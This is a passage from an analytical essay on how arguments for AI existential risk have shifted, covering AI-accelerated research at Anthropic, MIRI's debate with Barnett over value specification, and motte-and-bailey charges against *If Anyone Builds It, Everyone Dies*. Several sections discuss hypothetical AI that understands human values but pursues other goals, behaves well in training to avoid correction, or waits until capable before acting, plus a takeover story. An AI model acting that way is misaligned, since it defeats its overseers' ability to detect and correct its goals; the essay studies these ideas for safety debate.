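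3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes the requirement up to perhaps ten times as much work.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to this estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI deserves less of the credit. The company had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

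software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

By this formula, tripling the rate of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only about 4.2 times as much if computing power doubles. A thousand times as much labour, with the same computers, would speed up software progress about 45 times, close to the fifty that Yudkowsky guessed in 2017.

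Anthropic has a formal threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. Because an expectation is enough, the company could meet the threshold before anyone had observed such a doubling. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

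The evidence matches the 2008 premise in some respects but not in others.

| Part of the 2008 premise | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up the research that improves AI | Supported: about twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, with AI probably a major cause |
| Each improvement makes the next one come faster | Undecided: METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but one doubling is not a series |
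| The AI rewrites its own code | Not matched: models help a company's staff to build new models |
| One AI leaves all others behind | Not matched: several companies are developing competing models |
| The rise takes weeks or hours | Not matched: about two years of progress at the old rate took one year |

A neural network's abilities lie mainly in numerical weights learned in training, so even a model that wrote all of a company's software would not be editing itself in the way a seed AI was supposed to. Improving models this way also requires computing power for experiments. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours limiting that computing power, which would do much less to control a program that could improve just by rewriting itself.

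The undecided row matters most for future progress. If the doubling is a single step, Anthropic will make two years of progress every year. If each improvement shortens the time to the next, as in the series that adds up to 24 months, progress could become explosive without a seed AI. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating this second pattern leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this possibility very seriously but lists reasons it might not happen, including errors in the estimates and bottlenecks nobody has yet observed. He also recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent that year, so the acceleration surprised at least one well-informed forecaster.

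Even a single doubling of the pace of AI progress matters to the dispute between Collier and Harms. Gradualists count on people having time to learn from weaker systems, and a doubling would cut ten years of that practice to five. This supports the pessimists' view of the one try, though it falls well short of making failure certain. It also gives supporters of the original argument a legitimate reason to bring self-improvement back into it, if they mean companies using AI to build better AI rather than a single program that rewrites itself in a week.

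## Human values as a test case

Early writers expected self-improvement to make AI powerful quickly. Their argument that a powerful AI would also have the wrong goals rested partly on the premise that human values are too complex to put into a machine. By 2023, language models could discuss those values about as well as most people. Critics took this as evidence against the premise, while its defenders replied that it had never been about what an AI could discuss.

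The premise can mean at least three things:

- *Understanding:* AI will not understand what people value.
- *Specification:* People cannot write down what they value in a form that a machine can use.
- *Caring:* AI will understand what people value and pursue something else.

Each of these would be a reason to think that powerful AI will not share human values. A writer could therefore swap one for another without changing the more abstract premise, and readers might not notice. Matthew Barnett accused MIRI of something like this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, collected old passages to show that MIRI's writers had once treated both specification and caring as hard problems. He thought they now talked as if only caring had ever been hard.

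### What the early texts claim

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. In his example, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump doesn't accept instructions in English, so you show it her photograph and specify that she should end up as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You could keep adding exceptions, but you also care about her health, her state of mind and the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it leaves out any part of human morality.

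This story is about specification. The Pump has no mind, so the story can't show that an intelligent machine would fail to understand people. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a preface saying that the essay had always been about the complexity of what people would have to make an AI want, not about what it could understand. The preface came too late to be evidence of what he thought in 2007. But his conclusion in the original essay was also about what the genie wants, since he wrote that a genie is safe only if it shares the values behind your wish.

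Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. If so, even a small mistake in specifying those morals could be disastrous, however well the AI understood them.

The caring claim was in print by 2013, when Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI, wrote an essay around the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". In the passage that Barnett quotes, programmers who don't fully understand human values write the goals of a seed AI. The AI becomes a superintelligence that understands those values but still pursues the goals the programmers wrote. Bensinger was therefore making both the specification claim and the caring claim.

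The same was true of MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes in its 2017 version. Citing a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the agenda warns that building a system that can figure out what people intended isn't enough. Humans, for example, know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and use contraceptives anyway. The agenda says that writing out people's intentions for a machine is implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks, and recommends building systems that learn values from data, much as programs learn to recognise cats.

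None of these passages claims that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

### Barnett's case

Barnett agreed that MIRI never made the understanding claim, and asked readers not to attribute that accusation to him. His essay is about specification, which he counts as solved if people have a function that can rate how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. An AI that merely understood human values would not be enough, because it might lie about them or stay silent.

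GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, seemed to Barnett to be close to such a function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model like this and use its answer as the measure of how good the outcome is. He did not think this would make any AI *care* about the answer.

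He cited several passages to show that MIRI had expected specification to be hard. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about. A page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, described a hypothetical function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to the page, such a function would "probably" solve "the whole problem", but by 2017 nobody had formally proposed one that survived criticism.

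Barnett also suggested that MIRI may have been so pessimistic because its writers expected AI to understand language only just before it reached human-level general ability, too late to use that understanding for alignment. Bensinger had already acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. This assumption was clearly wrong. In the old story, people had to specify their values unaided, but AI can now help them do it before any AI is powerful enough to take over.

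Barnett cited a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky praised the line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". A reader of Barnett's essay objected that the line was about how soon superintelligence would come after language understanding, not about alignment. The objection is fair, but the comment still fits Barnett's suggestion about the order in which Yudkowsky expected events.

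### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what humans approve of. He distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers, and wrote that the complexity of human values makes alignment harder because developers have to get something complex into the AI's *preferences*. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, though they were never the main obstacle. He conceded that nobody at MIRI had expected GPT-4, so they had not worded their old explanations to rule out this misunderstanding.

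Soares pointed out that, according to the abstract of the 2016 paper Barnett had quoted against him, even a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also remembered telling staff at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. He thought aiming an AI at any chosen goal was at least 80 percent of the problem. The rest, in his view, was finding a goal that would still be good when a superintelligence pursued it with all its power, and answering everyday moral questions well does not achieve that.

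Bensinger explained that the cauldron was a puzzle for theorists. Nobody could write a formal description of a powerful agent that would fill a cauldron and then stop, without dangerous side effects. MIRI hoped someone would find this annoying enough to solve. He said that MIRI would probably have used the same example even if robots could already fill buckets. He also criticized his own side's writing, calling MIRI's term "value specification" confusingly vague. Some points in his 2013 essay now seemed to him false or unclear, including its suggestion that people could write an AI's goals by hand.

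Barnett replied that all three had answered a claim he had explicitly rejected. He then asked what standard a specification of human values had to meet. If ordinary human judgement was good enough, GPT-4 was close to solving a problem that the Arbital page had called unsolved. If it wasn't, he couldn't see why Soares had illustrated the problem with a broom, or why Yudkowsky would prefer to enhance human intelligence before building superhuman AI, since enhanced humans would not have superhuman moral judgement either.

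One participant answered that Yudkowsky seems to regard enhanced humans as the least bad option, not a safe one. A good neighbour would not necessarily make a good "god-emperor", and people have thought very little about how to be one.

Another participant suspected "some motte and bailey". MIRI's defenders said that superhuman AI would have to meet a much higher standard than GPT-4 had, but they illustrated the danger with an AI that might misunderstand a request to rescue someone's mother. The examples did invite the reading that MIRI was claiming AI would fail to understand people. To show a motte-and-bailey, though, a critic would also have to show that someone at MIRI went back to that claim once the critics had gone, and none of Barnett's passages contains it.

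### Why an AI might understand and not care

Bensinger argued that "reality bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that is wrong about chemistry or psychology will make bad predictions, and training will correct it. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds, but it learns to want more digits of pi. If it realises that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, it will do as well in training as an AI that really values diamonds, so training will not correct its goal.

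A critic replied that developers choose what training penalises, so they can make it punish unkind behaviour as reliably as it punishes false predictions. Bensinger's example shows that good behaviour in training can't prove that an AI has the right goal, but it doesn't show that training usually produces a wrong one.

Another commenter set aside who had said what and gave a reason to expect an AI to learn the wrong goals. Suppose that training favours whichever goal is simplest to describe using what the AI already knows, and that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chance of being learned. If, to use invented figures, "do what people value" takes 50 bits and some rival goal takes 40, the rival is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. A more knowledgeable AI might need only 30 bits for human values, but if it needs only 20 for the rival, the rival is still about 1,000 times as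 likely. On this view, a better understanding of human values helps only if it shortens their description by more than it shortens the descriptions of rival goals.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth used a thought experiment to question whether good answers reveal anything useful about an AI. He imagined a computer so powerful that it predicts text by simulating the physics of the whole world. It would answer moral questions just as people do, but it would contain no separate concept of human values that a developer could find and turn into its goal. GPT-4 works very differently, and Wentworth accepted that research on the internal workings of models could provide relevant evidence, but he argued that GPT-4's answers alone could not.

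### How much GPT-4 should change an estimate

The commenter Linch restated Barnett's argument in a way that Barnett largely accepted. If a 100-line program had specified human values perfectly, everyone would have concluded that human values are fairly simple. GPT-4 is a much larger program and specifies them less perfectly, but by the same reasoning it should still move opinion in that direction. Bensinger replied that GPT-4 has learned many very complicated things, so its learning human values doesn't show that they are simple.

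Bensinger also pointed out that people could always have specified values with a short instruction such as "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good". If that didn't solve part of the alignment problem, he didn't see why asking GPT-4 would. Others answered that a person on the phone is too slow and knows too little about the decision, whereas a language model could judge every step of an AI's work. This is an advantage during training, though it still depends on the AI coming to care about the judgements.

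How much anyone should change their mind depends on how hard they thought it was to specify human values. Suppose a good outcome requires developers both to specify those values and to make AI care about them, and that the chance of making AI care is 30 percent. Suppose also that everyone concludes from GPT-4 that the chance of specifying the values is 90 percent.

| Chance of specifying values, as judged before GPT-4 | Overall chance of success before | Overall chance after |
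|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 9 percent | 27 percent |
| 80 percent | 24 percent | 27 percent |

People in the top row should triple their estimate, while those in the bottom row should hardly change theirs. Barnett read the old texts as if MIRI belonged nearer the top row, and Soares placed himself nearer the bottom. Their disagreement about how to read those texts was therefore also a disagreement about how optimistic MIRI should have become.

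### AI that people craft and AI that they grow

Collier makes a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that AI will have alien values partly because developers "grow" it through training rather than craft it by hand. Collier notes that Yudkowsky had already predicted alien values in 2006, when he expected people to craft AI. She believes he expected takeoff to warp an AI's values, in which case it would hardly matter how the original system was built. She adds that growing AI from human writing might make its values *less* alien. When chatbots flatter users into dependency, for instance, the explanation is the familiar one that flattery keeps customers coming back.

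In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms disputes this history and remembers the problem as one of specification. Harms adds that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or even a process that would arrive at them. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter supports this memory, because in it programmers who specified the wrong thing would fail even if the AI's values never changed during takeoff. This shows that Yudkowsky had an argument other than the one Collier describes, though he may have used both.

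Collier's logical point holds either way. If Yudkowsky expected alien values from both crafted and grown AI, the fact that developers now grow AI can't be what first convinced him, though it could still be a good additional reason. It would help both sides to ask what way of building AI would *not* lead to alien values. Harms's version of the argument implies that any method would qualify if it let developers reliably choose an AI's goals.

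Harms also quotes Yudkowsky on why the book gives little emphasis to the fragility of value. In the old picture, developers almost succeed in giving an AI human values, but it cares about love, happiness and honour and not music or freedom. Yudkowsky now thinks the technology is too poor to get that close. He expects training to instil goals that look roughly right in familiar situations. In other situations, he thinks, an AI would satisfy those goals in ways far from what the developers hoped.

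Under the entailment test, he has replaced one concrete premise with another. He has not retreated to a safer claim, because he now expects developers to miss by a wider margin than he previously expected. The new premise needs its own evidence. GPT-4's good behaviour in familiar situations is compatible with it but doesn't particularly support it.

### What the paperclips were for

The paperclip maximiser, probably the best-known example in this literature, has two readings. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a factory AI that converts the Earth into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. Readers often take this as a warning about badly worded orders. Yudkowsky has since said that the example was meant to be about tiny molecular shapes that an AI might come to value by accident, without anyone asking for paperclips.

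On the first reading, people specify the wrong goal, whereas on Yudkowsky's they fail to control which goal the AI acquires. His reading suits neural networks much better, but he had the idea before they became successful. In his 2006 chapter, he asks whether an AI trained to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them. This doesn't prove that he had the same idea in mind whenever he mentioned paperclips. Readers of Bostrom's factory story also had no reason to suspect this meaning, since its AI has the goal that people gave it.

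### Applying the four tests

The conclusion that powerful AI may have bad goals doesn't depend on the specification claim. If developers can't instill a goal in an AI, it hardly matters how well they can describe it. The specification claim gave more support to the conclusion that failure is nearly certain, because it implied that developers had two hard problems to solve instead of one.

People's use of contraceptives shows that an intelligent being can understand a purpose without sharing it, but not how often training will produce such a being. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises well. He adds that this doesn't immediately imply that smarter AI will be easy to align.

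The caring claim needs to rule out some observations, and one commenter on Barnett's essay asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's view on this, said he would change his mind if, for example, nobody could trick language models into misbehaving, even without separate filters. But he also held that current models *do* care about people's preferences, and that the problem was always to make powerful AI care *robustly*. The qualifications "powerful" and "robustly" each make the claim harder to test on existing models.

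As a test of specification, Soares predicted that upcoming models trained only on pre-1991 data would not independently propose that a superintelligence should work out what people would want after careful reflection. He and others consider this approach better than listing values directly.

*Openness.* Bensinger did well here, since he admitted both the surprise about language and the faults in his essay. Yudkowsky labelled and dated his preface instead of quietly rewriting the original. He also wrote that language models were a small reason for hope, but that the success of deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism, because nobody can see clearly how such systems work.

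### What the old texts can settle

Two writers might both say today that AI will understand human values but not care about them. Suppose one said the same in 2013, while the other said then that no machine would ever grasp what people mean by "happiness" and changed position after GPT-4. The second writer may now be right, but should admit the mistake and explain what else supports the new claim. Barnett thought MIRI's current arguments matter far more than any errors it made ten years earlier. A commenter replied that past errors matter too, especially if they are all in the same direction, because they show how much trust a writer's new arguments deserve.

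Bensinger and Soares resemble the first writer, since both published the caring claim years before GPT-4. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay at least implies it. The texts therefore show that MIRI did not invent the claim to escape the evidence from language models, and that MIRI did at some point consider specification a serious difficulty.

They don't show how much weight each writer gave to the two problems. In his 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for AI to learn values *and* in making sure the AI acted on them, but he didn't say which was harder. His figure of 80 percent comes from 2023. Bensinger says that in 2014 MIRI regarded specification as a smallish but real part of the problem, but this too is a later recollection. Wentworth believes all three would have accepted his summary of their views as readily in 2016 as in 2023, though he concedes that none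 of them had ever explained those views very clearly. Barnett accepts that nobody can prove what they would have said. Yudkowsky wished someone had archived all his old conversations on the subject so that he could search them for proof.

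## Stating the thesis with and without its qualifications

The plainest form of the charge is that authors use a strong thesis and a weak one interchangeably. Critics can make it from a single book, whereas they needed many texts to compare what MIRI's writers said about self-improvement or human values in different years. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out two qualifications in the book's full thesis, which Kraus (2025) quotes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Yudkowsky and Soares write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

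Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that the book often states the qualified thesis but also frequently states or implies the unqualified one. He is sympathetic to the qualified version, but has "a huge problem with equivocating" between the two. He still recommends the book, although he rejects its thesis, and thinks its first two parts are the best explanation for general readers of why AI might be misaligned.

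### From the qualified thesis to the title

Shlegeris describes two arguments that could connect the versions. Each needs what he calls a "tricky hypothesis".

*If the world stays much the same:*

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. *Tricky hypothesis:* people will build superintelligence in a world very similar to today's.
3. Therefore, everyone will die.

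*If the world changes:*

1. If anyone built superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. However, the world may be very different by then. Superintelligence may be decades away, fairly powerful AI may have been in use for some time, and researchers may have much more experience.
3. *Tricky hypothesis:* these differences don't affect the outcome.
4. Therefore, everyone will die.

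The world would stay much the same if superintelligence arrived very soon, or if weaker AI had hardly any effect. Shlegeris used to argue this way, until he began to change his mind about how fast AI would improve. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the other argument, because they neither commit to a date nor claim that weaker AI will be unimportant. He complains that they say almost nothing about how the world might change, or why the changes wouldn't help.

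Kraus finds a similar gap in the book's story about Sable. The company that builds Sable does no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years. Kraus considers these assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable.

The book's own qualification makes it harder to claim that changes won't matter. If better techniques and understanding made no difference, there would be no reason to mention them, so the claim must be that techniques won't improve *enough*. Bensinger defends this version, saying that MIRI considers present alignment work insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked in reply how anyone could be so confident that alignment work will be insufficient, when researchers may have help from advanced AI and may find ways to gain more time.

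Suppose a reader fully accepts the qualified thesis, and assumes that someone will build superintelligence. The reader gives a 30 percent chance that the builders will use techniques like today's, and a 70 percent chance that they will use better ones. If the better techniques fail half the time, the chance that everyone dies is

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5) = 65 percent.

The total would reach 90 percent only if the better techniques failed about 86 percent of the time, and the qualified thesis gives no reason to expect that.

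MIRI's essay *The Problem* claimed that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human. A critic replied that this had not been true of chess, Go, mathematics or writing code. A defender agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic" and suggested a milder version, in which people usually can't compete within a handful of years after AI starts to rival professionals. With that qualification, AI systems about as good as people might exist for several years before far better ones, and critics thought this substantially complicated the essay's argument. One estimated that a three-year period at that level would make a takeover only a third as likely.

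Shlegeris also has doubts about the qualified thesis. He finds the arguments much stronger for a vastly superhuman AI than for a barely superhuman one, and he isn't sure that a takeover would kill everyone. He thinks a vastly superhuman AI might even kill fewer people, because an AI only just able to take over might have to kill people to do so, even if it would prefer not to.

### Whether "it" includes the qualification

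Some readers of the review defended the title by saying that "it" means superintelligence built with techniques like today's. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this in their first chapter and needn't repeat it every time. One reader added that the two think alignment is possible in principle, but that people are much further from solving it than from building an AI they can't control.

This clarification is fair as long as the people who make it are consistent with it elsewhere. MIRI's policy is consistent with it. In its essay, MIRI asks people not to build superintelligence at least "until a scientific consensus exists" that they can do so without destroying themselves. Waiting for a consensus would be pointless if every possible superintelligence were fatal. Yudkowsky's forecasts go further. According to Kraus, he told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 percent chance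 of being killed by AI. To be that confident, one has to believe that people will build superintelligence before they know how to make it safe.

Another defence relies on the word "anyone". A reader pointed out that a good alignment method might not help unless every company used it. This is a real reason to think that progress on alignment might not change the outcome, and it fits Shlegeris's own worry that many ways to prevent a takeover require every company with dangerous models to act competently. But to justify near certainty, the authors would also have to show that the careful companies, governments and their AI systems couldn't stop a careless company's AI.

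One reader suspected that the complications had been left out deliberately, guessing that a carefully hedged warning would change few minds, while a blunt one had an even chance of starting a large public discussion. Another replied that people should say shocking things only if they are true, and that Yudkowsky would have chosen a different title if he had shared Shlegeris's views. Yudkowsky appears to believe the unqualified thesis, so the title is probably sincere. But the unqualified thesis still needs support that the qualified one doesn't provide.

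### The weaker claim that critics accept

Shlegeris would be "entirely on board" with the weaker claim that it is unclear whether humanity will survive, and that people should demand that AI developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low, which they are not on track to do. Collier would likewise have accepted a more modest book. She objects that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI *will* destroy humanity, when they could have argued that it *might*.

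MacAskill made a similar point in his exchange with Bensinger. He would not dispute that the risk is worryingly high, but he thinks the book argues for more than that. He puts the risk at 1 to 10 percent.

Bensinger argued that MacAskill's hopes depended on several doubtful premises. He wrote that nobody could be more than 90 percent sure that all of them were true, so a race to build superintelligence had at least a one-in-ten chance of ending in ruin. He added that anyone would stop before putting their family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. MacAskill replied that a 10 percent chance of ruin was neither what the book argued for nor what he had been arguing against.

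Bensinger did not give up the stronger claim, although this looks like a retreat to a weaker one. In the same reply, he compared slower AI progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He was arguing that even a much lower risk would be a reason to stop, which is consistent with believing that the risk was far higher.

Bensinger later told Shlegeris that he most wanted people to agree that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, that AI companies are wildly irresponsible, and that governments should get involved and monitor computing power. He considered these points "overwhelmingly more important" than whether the risk is 20 to 50 percent or much worse. Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims matter most for decisions, but said it was reasonable for MacAskill to respond to a stronger claim that the book emphasises. Bensinger accepted this but thought reviewers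 should also emphasise the points everyone agreed on.

Bensinger therefore does fairly well on Chappell's first test, whether the arguer would be satisfied if critics joined them in the motte. He would have felt "dramatically more positive" about MacAskill's review with one more sentence saying that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. MacAskill has since said that he believes this. Bensinger's answer shows that he values the weaker claims for their own sake, but it also concedes Shlegeris's criticism of the book. If the weaker claims matter most, Yudkowsky and Soares gave the most prominence to a claim that their case for action may not have needed. Bensinger's satisfaction also doesn't settle whether they would be satisfied, since they want an actual halt.

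The exchange also shows how readers can overlook an author's qualification. MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Shlegeris took this as a clear statement of concern, but Bensinger thought it might be a polite description of a one-in-10,000 risk. Bensinger inferred that MacAskill wanted governments to let the race continue. He admitted to Shlegeris that he had been overconfident, and MacAskill later denied wanting this. According to Shlegeris, people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as "Y guarantees that this will be fine".

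Critics of MIRI make the same kind of mistake. One participant described the book's proposal as a ban on owning more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI. The book actually suggested eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 as a possible threshold for international monitoring.

### Whether the weaker claim supports a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Shlegeris considers relatively incremental measures much more promising. MacAskill favours combining many technical and political measures, including ways to slow AI down at the critical time. Kraus thinks less drastic measures could be valuable, but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

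The size of the risk doesn't settle this disagreement. Suppose three readers make these invented estimates of the chance of catastrophe:

| | No new measures | Milder measures | A halt | Extra benefit of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Bill | 20% | 8% | 6% | 2 points |
| Cath | 20% | 19% | 5% | 14 points |

Bill and Cath agree about the danger, but Cath has a much stronger reason to support a halt because she expects little from milder measures. Bill might still support one, since two percentage points are a great deal when everyone's life is at stake, but he would have to weigh them against the disadvantages of a halt. MacAskill, for example, warns that a badly implemented halt could let less advanced developers catch up, leaving more competitors when the race resumed.

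The claim that the risk is unacceptably high justifies doing something, but it doesn't show that milder measures would fail. The unqualified thesis does imply that they would fail, because if everyone dies whenever anyone builds superintelligence, only measures that prevent people from building it are useful. MacAskill notes that someone could consistently put the risk at 10 percent and believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knows of nobody who holds that view.

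The qualified thesis is that superintelligence built with today's techniques would kill everyone. If this is true, nobody should build it with those techniques. That justifies a ban on building superintelligence until the techniques are good enough, but leaves open whether governments must stop research now, while AI is still much weaker. To justify stopping now, Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that safety research won't catch up in time or that a later ban would come too late.

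People can also disagree less about policy than their words suggest. One reader of Shlegeris's review had never heard a realistic story in which humanity survives without agreeing not to build superintelligence "for quite a while". Another reader offered a story in which the US government and leading companies gain several years for safety work, keep control of AI about as capable as top human experts, and make it trustworthy enough to align its successors. The first reader replied that several years *was* quite a while, and the second agreed that their views were probably closer than they had thought.

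Presenting a halt as the only answer can also put people off. MacAskill recalls trying to persuade someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. He failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they were sure would never happen. Bensinger replies that calling a policy unrealistic can make it so. He advises people who would support government action only in certain circumstances to say so openly, stating the policy together with its qualification: "If X is true, then governments should do Y."

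### Other accusations of motte-and-bailey

One of the most developed uses of the phrase "motte-and-bailey" against arguments for AI risk is in the forum discussion *AI Doomerism in 1879*. It is about a chapter by the novelist George Eliot whose narrator fears that machines will learn to repair and reproduce themselves and replace humanity. A commenter called Matthew argued that if people could foresee the case for doom in 1879, it can't depend much on the details of modern AI. He then distinguished the claim that advanced AI *could* be dangerous, which needs little evidence, from the claim that doom is *likely*, which needs much more.

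Matthew imagined someone who gives doom a 5 percent chance on the basis of nineteenth-century reasoning, and a 95 percent chance after seeing modern AI. Most of that person's concern would have to come from the modern evidence. To move the odds from 19 to 1 against doom to 19 to 1 in favour, that evidence would have to be 19 × 19 = 361 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. The general idea that machines might surpass people can't justify this change, because the 5 percent already took it into account.

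Another commenter replied that evidence from modern AI could raise the estimate simply by indicating that human-level AI will come sooner. For example, suppose someone thinks doom is 80 percent likely if such AI comes soon, and ignores the danger if it comes later. If the chance of its coming soon rises from 10 to 60 percent, the chance of doom rises from 8 to 48 percent. Matthew objected that an earlier arrival doesn't in itself make doom more likely, since people could always have expected AI to come eventually. This is correct unless the extra years would have made AI safer, so the commenter's argument needs a premise about what people would do with more time.

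Matthew's distinction is useful, but he did not show that anyone had committed a motte-and-bailey. He cited the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an example of the strong claim, but did not show that they had retreated from it. One of his main opponents thought the old, simple arguments could justify an estimate above 5 percent but not above 50. This opponent did not personally think doom was more likely than not, and so had no stronger claim to return to. Matthew also had to explain partway through that by "belief in AI doom" he meant a probability above 50 percent, so some of the argument was about a qualification he had not stated.

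A reader of MIRI's essay made a similar accusation, complaining of "a bait and switch". The reader had asked why superintelligence was a worry if current techniques wouldn't lead to an intelligence explosion, and people responded by listing problems that would remain if progress were slow. The reader considered those problems small and ordinary. The accusation is fair if those people still use the small problems to argue for a risk of extinction. It doesn't apply to Harms, who expects a catastrophe even if progress is fairly slow.

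In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano complains that Yudkowsky conflates having only one critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. His complaint is harder to dismiss as a sceptic's misunderstanding, since he thinks AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. One reader of Shlegeris's review suggested that Yudkowsky means people can't learn *enough* beforehand. This claim is more plausible, but it requires an estimate of how much people need to learn and how much they will.

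People have also made these accusations against sceptics of AI risk. In the discussion of Eliot's chapter, one commenter pointed out that nineteenth-century people could also have said that machines are only tools and will always obey. By Matthew's reasoning, this would cast doubt on anyone who now argues on technical grounds that AI is safe.

In another forum discussion, a commenter called the widespread impression that people who predict doom have always been wrong a "motte-and-bailey", and thought it unfair to demand an airtight argument from anyone who challenges it. But a motte-and-bailey is a way of arguing, so to support the charge the commenter would need to identify a particular sceptic who said that AI poses no serious danger, defended only the claim that doom isn't certain when criticised, and then went back to saying that there was nothing to worry about.

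## What evidence can count for or against an abstract premise

An observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the old odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose testers spend a year checking whether a company's AI systems ever break the rules of their tasks, and a reader is undecided about two claims. The concrete claim is that this company's training method makes its systems reckless. The abstract claim is that AI training tends to produce unintended goals of some kind.

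| | Chance of a breach if the claim is true | Chance if its rival is true | Likelihood ratio of a breach | Confidence after a breach | Confidence after a year without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete claim | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| Abstract claim | 50% | 45% | 1.11 | 53% | 48% |

A breach raises the reader's confidence in the concrete claim from 50 to 80 percent, but raises confidence in the abstract claim only from 50 to 53 percent. The abstract claim would need about thirteen independent breaches to gain as much support as the concrete claim gets from one.

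The abstract claim is hard to test because it covers versions that predict different things. AI systems with unintended goals might be clumsy, with an 80 percent chance of a breach, or they might be patient and behave well until they are much more capable, with a 20 percent chance. If the two versions are equally likely, the chance of a breach under the abstract claim is 50 percent. After a breach, the reader's confidence in the clumsy version rises from 25 to 42 percent, while confidence in the patient version falls from 25 to 11 percent. Confidence in the abstract claim, which is the sum of the two, rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

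Abstraction doesn't always have this drawback. If every version of an abstract premise predicts the same surprising observation, that observation supports the premise as strongly as it supports any of the versions.

### Whether survival is evidence of truth

The premises about unintended goals, the usefulness of power and the loss of human control have stayed in the argument since the 2000s. If writers would have kept a premise whatever they observed, its survival is not evidence that it is true, because it was certain to survive either way (a likelihood ratio of 1). If they would have kept it 95 percent of the time if it was true and 30 percent of the time if it was false, its survival roughly triples the odds that it is true.

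The survival of the premise about losing control counts for very little by this standard, because nobody has yet built an AI powerful enough to test it. The premise about unintended goals has been tested more. Developers have trained a great many systems since 2008, and those systems could have done just what their developers intended, but many did not. These failures are themselves the evidence for the premise, so anyone who cites both the failures and the premise's survival is counting the same evidence twice.

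### *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*

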